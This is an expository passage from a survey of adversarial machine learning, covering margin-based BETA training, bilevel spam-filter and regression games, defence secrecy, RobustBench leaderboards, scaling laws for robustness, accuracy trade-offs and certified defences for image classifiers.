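This can happen even if the attacker finds the exact maximum. Cevher and colleagues give the example of a linear classifier with two inputs and three classes, whose logits are (−x_2, −x_1, x_1). The input is (0, −1), the first class is correct, and the attacker has an ℓ2 budget of 0.8. The margin is the largest logit of a wrong class minus the logit of the correct class.

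| Attacker maximises | Perturbation | Logits | Loss | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | (0, 0.8) | 0.2, 0, 0 | 0.97 | Correct |
| Margin | (0.57, 0.57) | 0.43, −0.57, 0.57 | 0.92 | Wrong |

The first perturbation uses the whole budget to lower the correct class's logit, whereas the second uses part of it to raise the logit of one incorrect class, which is enough to change the prediction.

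A low worst-case cross-entropy would still guarantee that few inputs have adversarial examples, so Cevher and colleagues go too far when they conclude that replacing the error with cross-entropy removes all guarantees about the trained network's robustness. The mismatch between error and cross-entropy does waste effort, since the attack may select a point that the network already classifies correctly. It also misleads an evaluator who counts errors only at the points the attack selects.

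### An attack on the margin

Their alternative is BETA, short for "best targeted attack". For each wrong class j, the attacker starts at a random permitted point and takes gradient steps that raise the margin z_j − z_y, projecting back into the permitted region after each step. The attacker then keeps the perturbation that gives the largest margin across all the wrong classes. Ties aside, the largest margin in the region is positive exactly when an adversarial example exists, so an attacker who maximised the margin exactly would always find one if it existed, but gradient steps on a deep network can miss it.

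Aiming at each wrong class in turn was not new, and AutoAttack already does it for nine classes. Cevher and colleagues' main addition was to train against such an attack. The defender solves

min over θ of E[ L(θ, x + δ*, y) ]

where δ* maximises the margin within the budget. This is a two-level, or bilevel, problem, because the solution of the attacker's problem appears inside the defender's. The defender still moves first, as in the Stackelberg reading of ordinary adversarial training, but minimises cross-entropy while the attacker maximises the margin. If both players solve their problems exactly, the resulting loss also limits the error under attack. The limit is at least as tight as the one from ordinary adversarial training, because the loss at δ* can't exceed the highest loss in the region. With only two classes the two methods coincide, since cross-entropy then rises whenever the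 margin does.

The new problem is harder to solve correctly. The perturbation maximises the margin instead of the defender's loss, so Danskin's theorem no longer justifies ignoring how the perturbation shifts as the parameters change. That shift can affect the defender's loss to first order, but the BETA training algorithm ignores this effect. *A Doubly Stochastically Perturbed Algorithm for Linearly Constrained Bilevel Optimization* (2025) reports that three methods for two-level problems, none of them BETA, generally did better than PGD training and TRADES.

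Training also takes much more computation, because every wrong class needs its own search. Ten steps on CIFAR-10 require 90 attack gradients per image, compared with ten for PGD, and would require 9,990 on ImageNet. Ordinary BETA training then discards all but one of the perturbations. Cevher and colleagues describe a smoother version that trains on all of them, giving more weight to those with larger margins.

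### Results, and the claim about robust overfitting

The table gives accuracy in per cent for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8. "Best" is the version of the network that did best on held-out data, and "last" is the version at the end of training.

| Training | Clean, best | PGD (40 steps), best | PGD (40 steps), last | Auto-PGD, best | Auto-PGD, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 83.7 | 45.9 | 39.5 | 44.4 | 42.6 |
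| TRADES, 10 steps | 81.6 | 47.8 | 42.9 | 43.3 | 41.3 |
| BETA, 10 steps | 85.4 | 45.2 | 45.0 | 44.3 | 44.1 |
| BETA, 20 steps | 82.1 | 49.2 | 48.7 | 45.3 | 45.3 |

With early stopping, networks trained with ten-step BETA are about as robust as PGD-trained ones and have slightly higher clean accuracy. Using twenty steps raises accuracy under Auto-PGD by a point but doubles the computation again. However, the baselines are weak. Liu and colleagues' ResNet-18 networks did better with both PGD training and TRADES, even under the full AutoAttack.

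Late in training, accuracy under 40-step PGD fell by more than six points with PGD training but by only 0.2 points with ten-step BETA training. Cevher and colleagues infer that robust overfitting, the late loss of accuracy under attack on test images, results from the unsuitable training attack. The fall with PGD training was smaller under Auto-PGD, but the final network was more accurate under Auto-PGD than under plain PGD, so Auto-PGD was the weaker test there.

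The experiment shows that BETA training avoids the decline, but it does not show that the new objective is the reason, because BETA also searches from a separate random start for every wrong class. The published comparison lacks a fairer control that gives the cross-entropy attack the same number of starts. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, Robey's doctoral thesis, repeats these comparisons.

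Other methods remove the decline too. *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance* (2023) attributes robust overfitting to an imbalance between the two players of the min-max game, and proposes ReBAT to correct it. In tests reported in *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025), a ReBAT network had 50.72% accuracy under AutoAttack at its best and 50.70% at the end of training. Liu and colleagues' parameter mixing also stopped the decline on CIFAR-10. Changing the attacker's objective may be one cure, but these results make it unlikely that cross-entropy is the whole cause.

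As a test-time attack on nine leading CIFAR-10 networks, BETA left accuracy only 0.03 to 0.17 points higher than AutoAttack did and ran about five times faster. The targeted version of Auto-PGD, also run for 30 steps, was at least as strong as BETA on all nine, so the margin objective matched existing attacks but did not improve on them. *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (2024) describes a targeted attack that fooled more images than AutoAttack on every robust network tested, though on two ImageNet networks the difference was only 0.02 and 0.04 points.

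### Attackers with aims of their own

BETA's two players still agree on what counts as a success. Benfield, Coniglio and colleagues (2024), in *Classification under strategic adversary manipulation using pessimistic bilevel optimisation*, give them separate aims. The filter's owner chooses weights w to minimise a loss F over ordinary data and the attacker's data. The attacker then makes a choice a that minimises a different loss, f. The owner's problem is

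min over w of max over a in S(w) of F(w, a)

where S(w) is the set of all the attacker's best responses to w.

The inner maximum is there because the attacker may have several equally good responses that harm the owner to different degrees. Suppose two rewrites of a message earn a spammer the same profit against filter A, but one causes the owner a loss of 1 and the other a loss of 5. Against filter B, the spammer has a single best rewrite, which causes a loss of 3. An optimistic owner expects the spammer to pick the less harmful rewrite and chooses A, while a pessimistic owner chooses B. Benfield and colleagues take the pessimistic view. Brückner and Scheffer had avoided the problem of multiple best responses by penalising the squared distance that the attacker moves the data, which left only one.

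In the experiments, though, the attacker's loss is the owner's loss with the labels swapped, so anything that makes a spam message look more legitimate to the filter helps the spammer and hurts the owner. For a single message, rewrites that help the spammer equally give the owner the same loss, and the pessimistic tie-breaking rule changes nothing. The rule can matter only when the attacker has to trade one message off against another, so the tested game is closer to zero-sum than the general model.

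They let the attacker generate new spam by choosing how often each of 1,000 common words appears. They trained the filter on the earliest 2,000 emails in a collection from 1993 to 2007 and tested it on later years. It generally did worse than ordinary logistic regression on emails up to 2001 and better on later ones. They had expected this, because the generated spam probably didn't resemble the early messages. A test on fake reviews of phones and accessories showed a similar pattern.

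From 2003 on, their email filter beat Brückner and Scheffer's every year with at least one setting for the amount of spam the attacker generates. This is an easy test to pass, because the filter's owner has to choose the setting before the future mail arrives. The filter did best with smaller amounts, equal to 5% or 7.5% of the spam in the training set. The results also depended heavily on the attacker's starting word frequencies.

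### Keeping the message intact

An unrestricted attacker can defeat a spam filter with a message that is useless to a real spammer. Benfield, Coniglio and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial training with restricted data manipulation*, give the example of a fake warning about a compromised account. Changing "compromised" to "in danger" and "recover" to "fix" gave the attacker a loss of 0.869. A string of random letters gave a lower loss of 0.443, so an unrestricted attacker would choose it instead.

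The proposed remedy is to require a minimum similarity between the original and the altered message. The language model BERT turns each message into a vector, and the similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. It was 0.992 for the rewording and 0.735 for the gibberish, so a minimum of 0.9 excludes only the gibberish.

The restricted filter beat logistic regression in every test year on both emails and reviews, but the comparison used the best combination of settings for each year, which an owner could not have known in advance. Benfield and colleagues also ran the filter with fixed settings from 100 random starts, scoring it from 0 to 1, with high scores only if it recognised both spam and legitimate mail. The median score was within about 0.02 of logistic regression's in every year. The clearer benefit was that results varied much less between starts than they did with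 an unrestricted attacker.

The cosine limit restricts changes to the direction of a message's representation but not to its length. Multiplying every number in the representation by ten leaves the similarity at 1 but multiplies the filter's score by ten. A spammer whose message already looks legitimate could therefore lower their loss without limit. An altered representation may also not correspond to any message that someone could write.

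The gap matters more in *Countering adversarial evasion in regression analysis* (Benfield, Vuong and Zemkoho, 2025), where a seller misreports a house's features to raise its valuation. Suppose the valuation is half the sum of two features, whose true values are 0.4 and 0.6, so the true valuation is 0.5. A seller who wants 0.7 can multiply both features by 1.4, and their similarity to the true features is still 1. Any seller with a positive true valuation can reach any positive target this way. The valuer then loses the same amount to dishonest sellers whatever positive valuations the model gives, and so can do no better than ordinary regression on the honest data. The benefits in the experiments must therefore come from the points where the solver stops, which need not be true solutions.

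Those experiments used data on 4,898 wines and 414 houses, with simulated attacks on 10% of the test cases. Errors were lowest, and lower than with ordinary regression, when the attacker controlled only one wine or two houses during training. The advantage disappeared when the attacker controlled many more. The simulated attackers had the same kind of cosine limit as the attacker in the model, so the test favoured the model.

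In a linear model, an attacker with a limited amount of change puts most of it into the features with the largest weights, because those move the valuation most. The features that changed most are therefore probably the most vulnerable, whereas Benfield and colleagues treat those that changed least, such as a house's longitude, as the most vulnerable. A valuer should probably check the distance to the nearest station first, because it changed most.

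### Whether hiding the defence helps

A defender might also gain by keeping the defence secret. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2026) studies an attacker who can't inspect or query the target network and instead transfers perturbations from a substitute, called a surrogate. The defender chooses between a defended and an undefended network, and the attacker makes the same choice for the surrogate.

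The experiments covered nine attacks and 181 networks. On average, attacks worked best when the surrogate and target were of the same kind. The table gives the percentage of ImageNet images misclassified under one attack, VNI-FGSM, at a budget of 4.

| | Undefended target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended surrogate | 58.16 | 30.01 |
| Defended surrogate | 34.84 | 36.41 |

If the defender reveals which network it uses, the attacker chooses a matching surrogate, so the defender does best to use a defended network, and the error is 36.41%. If the defender hides the choice, the two players effectively move at the same time, and the equilibrium is mixed. The defender uses an undefended network 21.5% of the time and the attacker uses an undefended surrogate 5.3% of the time. The error is then 36.07%, which is 0.34 percentage points lower than when the defender reveals the choice.

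Secrecy helped in 11 of the 18 combinations of attack and dataset, by 0.02 to 1.04 points, and made no difference in the others. When the attacker could also choose among the nine attacks, secrecy made no difference on CIFAR-10 and helped by 0.18 points on ImageNet. These differences are small. The sampling error for one network on the 5,000 ImageNet test images is about 0.7 points, although averaging over many networks reduces it somewhat.

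The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of secrecy from that of randomisation, because Fenaux and colleagues don't allow a defender who moves first to randomise. By the minimax theorem, a defender who announced the 21.5% probability and hid only which network was in use would still have an error of 36.07%. The gain therefore comes from hiding which network was drawn. A defender who always uses a defended network gains nothing by keeping that choice secret if the attacker expects it.

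Hiding whether a network is defended helps much more against an attacker who guesses wrong. On CIFAR-10, defended networks misclassified 12.3% of images without an attack, 15.7% when VNI-FGSM used an undefended surrogate and 29.5% when it used a defended one. Earlier benchmarks had used only undefended surrogates, so they understated how well attacks transfer to defended networks.

Fenaux and colleagues assume that the defender can keep the parameters secret and limit queries. If the parameters leak, the mixed strategy becomes a liability, because a white-box attacker can fool an undefended network on almost every image.

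## How much robustness adversarial training gives

The best adversarially trained networks now classify about three-quarters of CIFAR-10 test images correctly under AutoAttack at a budget of 8 on the 255 scale, compared with 44% for Mądry and colleagues' network. On ImageNet, the best network classifies 71% of images correctly at a budget of 4. Most of the improvement came from more training images and larger networks, and it carries over only partly to other kinds of attack. Robust networks still make more mistakes on clean images than ordinary networks.

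### The best results so far

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks published networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack, or under a stronger attack if someone has found one. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues trained the top network on CIFAR-10 in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), and it still ranked first in June 2026, according to *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026). *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reported a slightly higher figure for a vision transformer, a network that cuts an image into patches and learns how they relate, but the leaderboard doesn't list that network.

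The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 in per cent. In a WideResNet's name, the first number is the layer count and the second is the width.

| Year | Network | Extra training images | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | WideResNet-34-10 (Mądry and colleagues) | None | 87.1 | 44.0 |
| 2019 | WideResNet-34-10 (TRADES) | None | 84.9 | 53.1 |
| 2020 | WideResNet-70-16 | None | 85.3 | 57.2 |
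| 2023 | WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million generated | 93.3 | 70.7 |
| 2024 | WideResNet-94-16 (Bartoldson and colleagues) | 300 million generated | 93.7 | 73.7 |
| 2025 | ViT-L/2 (Wu and colleagues) | Generated | 95.8 | 75.0 |

A WideResNet of width 16 has 267 million parameters with 70 layers and 316 million with 82, so the 94-layer network probably has about 365 million.

The runner-up on the leaderboard is a reason to be cautious about small leads. It adds a component called MeanSparse to what was then the top network, which raised accuracy under AutoAttack to 75.3%. A version of Auto-PGD that approximates the gradient through MeanSparse cut this to 73.1%, below the original network's score. Nobody appears to have published a similar test of the vision transformer, which leads by only 1.3 points.

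In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) trained a vision transformer with about one billion parameters. Its accuracy on ImageNet is 83.9% on clean images and 71.0% under AutoAttack, where the previous best was 59.6%. RobustBench doesn't include this network. Its highest ImageNet entry has 78.8% clean accuracy and 62.1% under attack, according to *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026).

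### More images, then larger networks

The two 70-layer networks in the table have the same design, but the one trained with 50 million generated images is 13.5 points more robust. Training methods also improved between 2020 and 2023, so the images may not account for the whole difference. Wu and colleagues isolated the effect of the images better by training one transformer design for the same number of epochs and varying only the share of generated images. Accuracy on clean images rose from 77.2% with original CIFAR-10 images alone to 94.4% with nine generated images for every original one, and accuracy under 40-step PGD rose from 56.9% to 73.8%.

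This fits Rice and colleagues' finding that extra data reduced robust overfitting. A network that sees mostly new images has less opportunity to memorise how to resist attacks on particular ones.

Model size and training time contributed less. After 2,000 epochs, the larger transformer had 72.2% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 71.3% for the smaller one. Training the smaller one for 6,000 epochs raised its accuracy to 72.5%, and training the larger one for 10,000 epochs gave the final 75.0%.

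Robustness on ImageNet depends on data in the same way. Wang and colleagues increased network size, dataset size and training length, and measured accuracy under 20-step PGD at a budget of 4. The compute column gives values relative to the first row.

| Network | Training images | Compute | Clean (%) | Under PGD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet, 1.3 million | 1 | 73.0 | 52.5 |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet | 3.4 | 74.8 | 54.7 |
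| ViT-H/14 | ImageNet | 11 | 76.5 | 54.9 |
| ViT-L/16 | With ImageNet-21K, 13 million | 3.4 | 75.8 | 56.1 |
| ViT-H/14 | With ImageNet-21K, longer training | 16 | 79.0 | 60.5 |
| ViT-H/14 | With a web collection of 1.3 billion | 77 | 83.3 | 68.2 |

When trained on ImageNet alone, ViT-H was only 0.2 points more accurate under attack than the smaller ViT-L. When both were trained for longer on the 13-million-image collection, the gap grew to 2.2 points, so the larger network needed the extra data to give much benefit.

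Because web images come with captions instead of class labels, Wang and colleagues used a fixed text encoder to turn each caption into a vector. They trained the image network to produce a matching vector, while the attacker tried to make the two differ. To save computation, they did most of the training on shrunken images with one or two attack steps, then trained briefly on full-size images with three steps. In a test on ImageNet, starting with one-step attacks gave the same final robustness as starting with three-step attacks.

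### Scaling laws

Would still more data and computation solve CIFAR-10? Bartoldson and colleagues tried to answer this with scaling laws, which are formulas that predict a network's loss from its size and training data. They trained WideResNets with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million generated images. They also varied image quality, measured by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which is zero when generated images match real ones statistically. With F for the FID, one of their formulas is

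L = A / N^α + B(1 + F)^s / D^β + E(1 + F)^t

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training images. L is the TRADES loss on test images, and the other letters are constants fitted to the results. A larger network reduces the first term and more images reduce the second. Neither affects the last term, which is the loss that would remain with unlimited computation. Its estimated value is 0.56 for one of the best image generators in the study, which has an FID of 1.76, and 0.48 for perfect images.

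Training takes about 7,822·N·D arithmetic operations. Minimising the loss for a fixed number of operations C gives

N ∝ C^0.48 and D ∝ C^0.52

so a defender with 100 times the computation should use a network about 9 times as large and about 11 times as many images. Earlier researchers had made their networks too large for the data. With the same computation as the previous record-holder, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network with 79 million parameters instead of 267 million, and its accuracy under AutoAttack was 71.6% instead of 70.7%.

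The formula predicts that accuracy under attack will level off near 90%. Human performance is also estimated at about 90%, and reaching it would take roughly 10^30 operations, even with unlimited perfect images. That is nearly a billion times the computation used for the study's best network, and would take 25,000 of the leading graphics processors of 2024 about 3,000 years.

The formula has good support within the range of the experiments, where it also predicted results for two image generators left out of the fit. The 10^30 estimate is much less certain, because it extends the curve by nine orders of magnitude and assumes the same family of networks and training method. The transformer result from the following year shows that a different design can do slightly better, but a gain of 1.3 points doesn't suggest that the estimate was far too pessimistic.

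### Images that no longer fit their labels

To find out why accuracy might level off below 100%, Bartoldson and colleagues looked at the 2,629 test images that their best network misclassified under AutoAttack. Three members of the team classified the attacked versions and then the clean originals, and GPT-4 classified the attacked versions. Assuming people would classify the other 7,371 images correctly, their average accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.5%.

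The team judged 727 of the attacked images to be invalid, meaning that they no longer clearly showed the labelled object. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four raters named the right class, or if one did so with high confidence. In 39% of the invalid images, the attack misled most raters into giving the same wrong answer as the network.

The 90.5% is a rough figure. It comes from three people who knew the project, and the attack targeted the network, not them. They also made mistakes on the clean originals, which are only 32 pixels wide. Their accuracy on the attacked versions was 25% lower. If that means percentage points, the attack accounts for about 6.6 points of the 9.5-point shortfall, and the rest would occur without it.

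Removing invalid images raises the network's accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5% and estimated human accuracy from 90.5% to 96.5%. The gap stays at about 17 points, so invalid images don't explain why the network is less accurate than people.

*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025), a reply to a critical test of a defence, also argues that changes within the usual budget can alter what people see. A lecture audience agreed with the attacker's chosen label for some images, but they picked from a short list of classes. This makes agreement more likely, so the result adds only a little evidence.

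### The cost in clean accuracy

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, proved that for some data no classifier can be both accurate and robust. In their example, one strong feature matches the label with probability p. Many weak features each have a tiny average η in the direction of the label, plus noise. As in the artificial data that Balcan and colleagues used, the weak features together identify the label almost perfectly, but an attacker with a budget of 2η can reverse all their averages. The weak features of an attacked input then look like those of a clean input from the other class, and a classifier that relied on them gives the wrong answer. For any classifier,

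accuracy under attack ≤ (p / (1 − p)) × clean error

With p = 0.7, a classifier with 1% clean error can have at most 2.3% accuracy under attack.

Photographs may not be like this. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) found that images of different classes in several standard collections are well over twice the usual budget apart. An attacker therefore can't make two images of different classes identical, so some classifier could in principle get every image right, clean or attacked. On this view, the loss of clean accuracy comes from training methods and limited data. The experiment with generated images supports this, because the extra images raised accuracy under attack and also raised clean accuracy by 17 points. But the distance between images in a collection doesn't rule out a trade-off altogether. The invalid images show that an attacker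 can sometimes make a photograph look like another class without reaching any real photograph of that class.

Bunzel measured the loss in clean accuracy for 186 robust networks from RobustBench by subtracting the clean accuracy of an ordinary network from that of the robust one. The table gives the average differences in percentage points.

| Threat model | Networks | Against the best ordinary network | Ten most robust, against the best | Against a matching design |
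|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 98 | −12.0 | −5.9 | −7.6 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 20 | −7.7 | −5.7 | −3.5 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 38 | −29.5 | −21.2 | −17.5 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 30 | −17.9 | −13.1 | −8.5 |

Comparing a robust network with the best ordinary network exaggerates how much accuracy is lost through adversarial training, because the ordinary network usually has a better design. Matching the designs removes much of this problem, but for about half the networks Bunzel had to use a related design instead of the same one. Matched comparisons can understate the loss, because many robust networks were trained on millions of extra images, while their ordinary counterparts often were not. A fairer test would be to train the same network on the same images with and without attacks.

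Adversarial training now reduces accuracy on clean images less than it used to. The transformer that Wu and colleagues trained is 3.7 points below the best ordinary CIFAR-10 network, a smaller gap than for any of the 98 networks that Bunzel studied. On ImageNet, the billion-parameter network is 7.1 points below the best ordinary network.

### Outside the trained threat model

The objective in adversarial training rewards a network for resisting one set of changes, but not for resisting others. Wang and colleagues compared ImageNet networks that were all trained against ℓ∞ attacks with a budget of 4, and also tested them against attacks measured in two other norms. The ℓ1 norm adds up the sizes of all the changes. The figures are accuracies under AutoAttack, in per cent.

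| Network | ℓ∞, 4/255 | ℓ2, 2 | ℓ1, 75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RobArch-L | 48.9 | 39.5 | 14.7 |
| Swin-B | 56.2 | 47.9 | 23.9 |
| ConvNeXt-L with ConvStem | 59.4 | 56.2 | 33.8 |
| ViT-g/14, one billion parameters | 71.0 | 70.4 | 46.7 |

The difference between the last two columns makes sense. A 224 × 224 colour image consists of 150,528 numbers. An attacker who spreads an ℓ2 budget of 2 evenly over them changes each by about 1.3 on the 255 scale, well inside the trained budget. With an ℓ1 budget of 75, the attacker can move 75 numbers from one end of the range to the other, which no attack in training was allowed to do. The largest network did better on all three measures, so the benefits of scale extend to norms not used in its training.

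An attacker with a larger budget of the same kind can also use perturbations outside the region covered in training. Accuracy can only fall as the budget grows, but it falls faster for some networks than for others. Tests by Scionis and colleagues showed that the best defence at one budget may not be the best at another.

Real attackers may not keep their changes within any norm bound. The CIFAR-10 network that Dai and colleagues trained against ℓ2 attacks alone had almost no accuracy against small geometric distortions of the image. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) covers cruder changes, such as masks and objects pasted over the image. Larger networks resisted these better, but attack success fell only with the logarithm of network size, so each gain needs a network several times larger. Six people kept their accuracy above 93% on the altered images.

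A network can also be too insensitive to change. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) reports images so heavily altered that people struggle to recognise them, although the network still classifies them correctly. The direct evidence about people comes from a pilot with only five participants. On CIFAR-10, a separate recognition program that stood in for human viewers fell to about 49% accuracy, while the attacked network stayed at 100%. Adversarial training didn't make these attacks any less successful, which is to be expected because its objective penalises a network for changing its answer too easily but never for failing to change it.

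### Defending against several attacks at once

A defender can include several attacks in training. For each image, the network can learn from the average loss over all the attacks or from the highest. The highest loss corresponds to an attacker who picks the best attack for each image, but finding it requires running every attack on every image. Choosing one attack at random for each batch takes less computation.

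The results are well below those for a single attack. Even the CIFAR-10 network that Dai and colleagues trained from scratch on four attacks classified little more than a third of images correctly under all of them. They suggest a less demanding standard for defenders who can't anticipate every attack. The defence may do worse for a limited period after a new attack appears, provided the defender can then restore its performance without losing protection against older attacks.

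*AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) reports that, for leading CIFAR-10 networks, worst-case accuracy is 23.5 percentage points lower than average accuracy across several norms. It also describes an earlier benchmark that tested 16 networks against nine attacks, each at 20 strengths, and found worst-case performance below random guessing. The strongest settings may explain some of this result, because a strong enough attack can defeat any classifier.

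### Do robust networks categorise images as people do?

Some researchers hoped that resisting small changes would make networks rely on the same features as people. Earlier studies gave this some support. In one, people shown images on which a robust and an ordinary network disagreed tended to agree with the robust one. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) instead compared robust networks with one another.

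They took four robust ImageNet classifiers, with 42% to 62% accuracy under AutoAttack, and generated images that split them in pairs. For networks f and g and different classes A and B, they searched for an image x that minimised

−ln f(A | x) − ln g(B | x)

which is low only when one network is confident of A and the other of B. The search altered the inputs of an image generator instead of individual pixels, so the results contained object-like shapes. Reznik and colleagues made 1,008 such images from eight classes, including lion, race car and container ship. Sixty participants chose between the two classes for 168 images each, so ten people judged every image.

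Four networks were compared with people on images designed to make two of the networks give opposite answers. Each network agreed with people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, whereas the majority choice of the other participants predicted a person's answer 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. The two networks always disagreed, so every human choice matched exactly one of them and the average over the four networks had to be 50%. The finding is that none of the four was closer to people than the others.

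Networks that weren't used to make the images provide better evidence. Reznik and colleagues tested 17 more networks of this kind, from RobustBench. The networks agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Networks that were more accurate under attack didn't clearly agree with people more often, although 17 networks are too few to rule out a modest link.

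The images were chosen because robust networks disagreed about them, so the 14-point gap doesn't apply to ordinary photographs. The study also didn't test ordinary networks on the same images, so it can't show whether adversarial training made the networks' classifications closer to people's. It does show that a network can be robust within a small region around each photograph and still classify images outside those regions differently from people.

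### Guarantees and official guidance

NIST's 2025 taxonomy lists adversarial training as one of three main mitigations for evasion attacks, along with randomised smoothing and formal verification. According to the taxonomy, adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on clean inputs and takes a lot of computation.

The other two methods can provide certificates, but with much lower accuracy. One CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench is proven correct on 32.2% of test images at the standard ℓ∞ budget of 8, and its accuracy under AutoAttack is 32.6%. Its worst-case accuracy is therefore known to within half a point, whereas the leading network's 73.7% under the same attack is only an upper bound. But the certified network classifies just 44.7% of clean images correctly, and its accuracy under AutoAttack is far below the leader's. Certificates also depend on correct software, and Talluri cites a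 study that found bugs in three established verification programs.
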